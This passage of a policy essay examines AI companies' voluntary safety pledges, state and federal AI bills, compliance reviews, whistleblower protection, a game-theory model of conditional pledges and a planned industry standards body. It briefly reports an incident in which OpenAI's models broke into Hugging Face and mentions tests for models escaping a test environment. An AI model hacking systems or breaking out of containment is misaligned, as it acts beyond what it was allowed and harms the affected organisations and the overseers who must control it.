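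That official, Attorney General Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September he served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An investigator can demand information that companies have not published, which the researchers who scored the White House pledges did not have.

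But Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models. Several of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death or injury, and the hack caused neither. The voluntary pledges had also failed to address how companies contain their tests, and legislators who copy an industry's practice are likely to copy its omissions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, which makes such gaps more serious.

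### What developers lobbied for

Companies that regarded their pledges as a step towards law might be expected to support laws requiring what they had already promised, but their record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticised the first version, won changes, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

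SB 53 was the narrower successor. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had at one stage included independent audits, but the bill passed without them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that it required what several developers already did and would stop competition from eroding those practices. OpenAI opposed the bill, although it had published a framework in 2023 and promised one again at Seoul. The company said it preferred national rules to a different law in every state. Businesses often make this argument, sometimes sincerely, so OpenAI's opposition does not prove that it wanted to be free to break its promise.

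OpenAI changed its position after its models broke into Hugging Face, and in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By mid-September several chief executives were calling for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". A company facing an investigation has reason to sound cooperative, but these calls are still some evidence against the view that the industry makes pledges only to prevent binding law.

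OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state rules on AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

A company that calls for regulation commits itself to very little until it specifies the terms. Anthropic specified terms in a confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted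 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Anthropic's draft would have let a developer release a model unless the government proved that it was dangerous. By contrast, the company's 2023 promise to pause unless it had adequate safeguards required the developer to show that it was ready. The draft would still have created a power to block models, which no pledge contains. Anthropic seems to want a binding law that leaves most release decisions to the developer.

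### The accord and the Senate

The most striking evidence that pledges replace law is that six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, the same day a senator blocked a bill that would have imposed mandatory safety reviews. Roll Call confirms that Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected.

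Warner's bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to enforce technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they threatened national security. Companies had agreed to government testing at Bletchley in 2023 without saying when testers would get a model, and the bill would have set that deadline.

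The order of events makes it unlikely that the accord killed the legislation:

- By 11 September, disagreements had reappeared in the talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
- On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.
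- On 16 September, the chance of a law before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.
- By 17 September, the Senate had blocked another request for unanimous consent, for a Republican's "kill switch" bill, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.
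- Early on 29 September, hours before the accord, Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

According to Roll Call, Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. The accord was not among his reported reasons. Warner was asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill without a committee vote, so someone would probably have objected anyway.

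The accord was still useful to people who did not want a law. After the White House lunch, Speaker Mike Johnson declined to commit to any legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles," with its internal controls and layers of review. Asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president advocated working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for the federal legislation that Trump opposes.

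All three men had reasons to resist regulation before anyone signed the accord. The accord gave them a better answer to reporters and may have taken some pressure off undecided members of Congress, but there is no direct evidence that it changed a vote. Officials and developers had been discussing voluntary reviews since August, so senators who expected a deal may already have felt less need to compromise, though nobody in the talks has said so publicly.

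Nor did the accord put an end to the bills. Warner promised to keep pushing, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported. By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models:

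- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve.

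Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

A weak federal law could displace strong state rules in a way that a pledge cannot. An earlier Senate draft would have given developers a "duty of care", an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could have demanded proof from developers that they were taking such steps. California can still enforce SB 53 against every company that signed the accord, but it would lose that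 power if Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker law.

### Would the laws have come anyway?

Europe would very probably have legislated without the pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before Seoul. The pledges had more influence on the Code, whose drafters could draw on a dozen published frameworks when deciding what to ask for.

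In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that codes of conduct, initially without penalties, should govern the most capable models in place of binding obligations. The other negotiators did not accept this. The attempt shows that governments, like companies, can try to substitute voluntary rules for law, and that they can fail when a law is already close to agreement.

California is a less certain case. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the Seoul pledge and when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks, so the pledge did not prompt his bill. But that bill failed, and the one that passed in September 2025 mainly required large developers to do things that many of them already did. The pledges had made such a law easier to pass, because a company that has published a framework can hardly say that publishing one is impossible. They may also have lowered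 the legislators' ambitions. California dropped audits and New York dropped its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, neither of which was a common voluntary practice in 2025. Lobbying and the fear of driving companies away would probably have weakened both bills somewhat anyway.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related worry about the EU. Companies help write the standards and have wide discretion in applying them, which could weaken the limits on AI agents even though the underlying duties are binding. On this account, pledge and law can merge, because the law requires a company to have a policy but lets the company decide most of its content.

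### Did pledges or deadlines improve the frameworks?

The pledge very likely prompted several companies to publish their first frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025. Drafts of the EU Code had been circulating since November 2024, so some companies may also have been preparing for European rules, but this does not explain why they published in the week of the summit.

No company published a first framework under the pledge after that month, although the pledge was still in force. Later improvements fit the legal timetable better, and the Future of Life Institute also linked the two. xAI, for example, published its overdue final framework 18 days after the EU's duties began and three weeks after it signed the safety chapter of the Code. This is only one company, so the timing could be a coincidence, and criticism of its late report on Grok 4 may have sped up publication.

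If legal deadlines were the main cause, companies covered by the laws should have revised their frameworks more than other companies. The evidence on this is thin. Cohere and Magic, which are probably too small for the American state laws to cover, have not issued second versions. But neither has Amazon, which is certainly large enough and signed the EU Code, though it may have given regulators a newer document that the public cannot see.

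A company can satisfy SB 53 with a complete, well-organised framework that never commits it to delaying a model.

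## What would make a pledge more likely to be kept?

California can hold a company to its own framework, but that helps only if the framework contains a promise worth enforcing. Clear wording, change logs, outside reviews and protection for staff would make a broken promise easier to spot, but they would not remove the competitive pressure behind most decisions to weaken a promise. Other proposals therefore make each company's promise depend on what its rivals do, or set up a shared body to police all the companies.

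### Wording that outsiders can check

After scoring the White House signatories, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations to governments that seek pledges:

- A commitment should be precise. It should state the goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.
- It should be targeted, either at particular companies or at one layer of the industry, such as developers that train their own models.
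- The public should be able to verify it. Companies could report after six months on what they had done about each commitment, and make clear whether they had changed their conduct because of it.

The seventh commitment of 2023 fails on all three counts. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and to advancing safety research and privacy and protecting children. "Empowering" could mean a bigger budget, a seat at a meeting or a veto. With invented numbers, a better version of that clause might read:

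> Each signatory that trains and releases its own AI models will appoint a head of trust and safety within 60 days. This person may delay the release of any new model by up to 30 days. Only the chief executive may overrule a delay, and must tell the board within a week of doing so. Six months after signing, and every year after that, the signatory will publish how many models it released, how many releases were delayed and how many delays the chief executive overruled. In its first report, the signatory will also state whether anyone at the company had the power to delay releases before it signed.

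The clause now includes a goal (that someone can delay a release) and a list of the evidence. It leaves out companies that mainly prepare data for other developers. The last sentence helps separate the pledge's effect from mere compliance. Research, privacy and child safety would each need its own clause, so a precise pledge would be several times as long.

Precise pledges have problems too. A company could appoint a timid safety chief and report no delays year after year, and readers would not know whether its models were safe or the chief was unwilling to object. Companies may also make precise pledges only about easy things, as they did in New Delhi. But vague wording makes both problems harder to see. Because xAI's honesty limit was a number, outsiders found within a week that the company had exceeded it.

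Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security, even though companies can object that publishing more would help attackers or competitors. Governments can also get tighter wording. Wang and colleagues note that the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse already followed some of their recommendations.

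### A record of what changed

Zhu's study of safety frameworks found that companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted or blurred 64% of the changes to what they had promised. A change log would fix this with little effort. For each altered promise, the company would print the old wording beside the new, say whether the duty became stricter or looser, and give its reason for the change. Anthropic's marked-up copies already provide part of this, and California requires large developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days.

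Marking loosened duties separately would help because a marked-up copy shows every edit, however minor, and a reader can miss the one that matters. The company would decide which duties to mark, and might judge its own changes too leniently, but readers could compare the two wordings and disagree.

A log also doesn't stop a company from weakening a promise just before it becomes inconvenient, but a notice period might. If companies had to announce any looser rule 60 days before it took effect, Anthropic could not have eased its security requirement eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard or delay the launch by 52 days. Companies would reply that they sometimes need to change a rule quickly because a new danger has appeared or an old test has stopped working. They could still tighten a rule at once, and an emergency exception could let them loosen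 one without notice if the board approved and the company publicly explained why.

### Reviews of whether a company follows its own framework

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company did what it had written down, rather than examining a model as most outside testers do. If Tarn's framework promises three weeks of testing, the reviewer needs the dates when testers received the last few models and when Tarn launched them. The reviewer doesn't need an opinion on whether three weeks is long enough, so the work is much easier than judging how dangerous a model is.

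Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a review of this kind about once a year, covering only whether the company had followed its main procedures. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to accept embedded evaluators who could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI backed a version of the FRONTIER Act that would have made such evaluators compulsory.

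Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing cannot change companies' behaviour without agreed standards of measurement, a way to report failed checks to outsiders, a requirement that the company fix the fault, and a clear division of responsibilities. Otherwise, she warned, an evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". Outside certification in the chemical industry had no measurable effect on accidents, which supports her warning.

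Voluntary pledges could supply some of what Bogen asks for. A company could promise in advance to publish the reviewer's main conclusions, and to correct each breach within 30 days or explain why it had not. This would not force a company to hold back a model, but managers would know that any excuse would have to withstand public scrutiny. A company that hires and pays its own reviewer can quietly replace one that finds too many problems, so it would be better for a regulator or a shared fund to choose and pay the reviewer.

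Elon Musk suggested that the developers test one another's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Competitors have the skill to do this and don't want to cover up for one another. But a rival could learn valuable secrets while testing a model, and would gain from any delay to its release. Nuclear operators also inspect one another's plants, but they rarely face that problem.

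### Protection for staff

When managers shorten a test to meet a launch date, employees are often the only people outside the decision who know. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture that tolerates open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

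The letter also identified a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, but breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal. An engineer who reported in 2024 that a company had ignored its own safety framework might have had no protection.

SB 53 has closed part of this gap in California, because an employee who reports that a large developer ignored its framework is now reporting illegal conduct. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. It probably excludes many contractors, as well as a salesperson who learns that the company launched a model before it had the test results.

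Companies worry that staff will leak secrets or pursue grudges. Those fears are reasonable if staff can only take a complaint to a newspaper, but less so if they can go to a regulator or an outside reviewer who already handles confidential material. A reviewer can also check a complaint against the company's records before anyone publishes it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

None of these remedies helps a company that keeps its pledge and falls behind its rivals. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this by binding each company only while its rivals also comply.

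Tarn and an equally imaginary rival, Beck, each choose whether to pause or to race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because both have time to make their models safe. If both race, each gets 1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Breaking a pledge costs 2, in lost customers and staff, if somebody detects it, and the chance of detection is *p*. Racing against a rival that pauses is therefore worth 4 − 2*p* on average. A conditional pledge lapses if the rival races, so racing then costs nothing extra. Tarn's payoffs are:

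| Tarn's choice | Beck pauses | Beck races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no pledge | 4 | 1 |
| Race, under a conditional pledge | 4 − 2*p* | 1 |
| Race, under an unconditional pledge | 4 − 2*p* | 1 − 2*p* |

Without a pledge, the companies face a collective action problem. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.

If its rival pauses, Tarn gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing, minus a penalty of 2 if outsiders catch it breaking its conditional pledge. If *p* is the chance of being caught, racing is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, so pausing is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Racing is worth 2.4 when *p* is 80%, so Tarn does better to pause, but it is worth 3.4 when *p* is 30%, so Tarn does better to break the pledge. A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. If the penalty were 5 instead of 2, a one-in-five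 chance of being caught would be enough.

Even with perfect detection, both companies could still race. If Beck races, the pledge lapses, and Tarn gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The pledge makes a joint pause possible, but both companies racing remains stable at every value of *p* because neither gains by stopping first.

Tarn must also believe that Beck will pause. If *q* is the chance that Beck pauses, pausing is worth 3*q* to Tarn and racing is worth *q*(4 − 2*p*) + (1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good when *q* is at least 1/(2*p*). With a 75% chance of detection, Tarn must be at least two-thirds sure that Beck will pause. With certain detection, Tarn must still be at least 50% sure, and with the minimum 50% chance of detection, Tarn must be completely sure.

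If both companies sign an unconditional pledge and *p* is above one half, each does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both racing is no longer stable. But if Tarn signs and Beck refuses, Beck will race, and Tarn will get less than the 1 it would have had without the pledge. A conditional pledge removes that danger and so is easier to sign, but it is weaker once signed.

The model leaves out a good deal. There are more than two frontier developers, and one careless company could release all the others from their promises. The payoffs may also be far less even. If racing alone were worth 10, a penalty of 2 would never deter it. Detection can also produce false alarms. Tarn could mistake a routine training run for a race, drop its pledge and start a real one. More hopefully, real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and might hold back this year to keep a rival's cooperation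 next year. The payoffs also count only the companies' gains and losses, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else.

### The calls for a shared slowdown

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all raised the possibility of slowing down together. Anthropic has promised in its policy since February to delay if every close competitor has strong safeguards, and Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its development. On 23 September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and international standards, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Demis Hassabis had written in July that a new standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories "if deemed necessary" (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*).

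The three companies have not agreed on what would start such a slowdown, how long it would last or who would decide whether a company had broken its pledge. Nobody can detect a violation without knowing when the pledge applies, so *p* in the game is close to zero. Each company can sincerely say that it will slow down if the others do, and all three can keep racing without breaking their word.

The statements may still help a little if they make each company more confident about the others. But they are weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company gains from a rival's pause whether it plans to pause or to race, and so has a reason to promise a pause either way. Actions that require some sacrifice are more convincing. OpenAI's two-week halt in some of its training and Anthropic's decision to let METR's staff see its internal work both gave rivals better evidence than a speech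 could. Amodei's evaluators would make broken pledges more likely to be detected if every laboratory admitted them.

A workable agreement would need more mundane details. For example, the companies could agree to all stop their largest training runs within 48 hours if the American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finds that any member's model can break out of a standard test environment. The halt would last 30 days, and evaluators would check records of computer use. Chinese developers and any American company that refused to join would carry on, but a company with a lead of some months could bear a 30-day halt, and the fixed end would limit what anyone could lose. Rivals who agree to hold back products may also face problems under competition law, so they would probably want a government's approval first.

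The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would have CAISI judge whether developers comply. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would let CAISI make developers set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into building them, and keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". They think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. An American company would then not need to trust its American rivals, because the same limits could bind all of them.

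### A standards body for the industry

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. According to SiliconANGLE, FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them.

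In Hassabis's plan, the AI body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests, and update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and companies would probably provide most of the money.

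Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reported that support was building. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block model releases from its first day.

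By September the companies were planning something weaker than either. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun talks before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

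The government had dropped out after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

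| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review, later compulsory | Undecided |
| Strongest power | Expulsion from the business | Keeping a model off the American market | Not set out |

Some of the planned work would fill gaps. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which is close to what Wang and colleagues asked for. If done well, this guidance would make clear what "empowering" a safety team means.

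The main danger is that the members would control the authority. They would pay for it, choose its leaders and decide what counts as a frontier model. They could set standards that they already meet, or require tests that Google can easily afford and a start-up cannot. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear a barrier to new competitors. Even well-qualified candidates have ties that could create conflicts of interest. Those discussed for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, which might need the authority's approval for its audits, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

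Supporters can answer that the companies have the expertise and computers that such tests need. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources for the job. But a regulator backed the nuclear operators' institute, and the SEC backs FINRA. A government supervisor would not have to run the tests, but someone outside the industry would have to approve the rules and hear complaints against the authority. The White House task force that oversees the September accord is one candidate. Stan notes that its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

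The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not publicly announced a launch, a chief executive or any enforcement powers. The six signatories of the White House accord have to engage their auditors by 31 December, so the first auditors may well start work before anyone has decided what qualifications they need.
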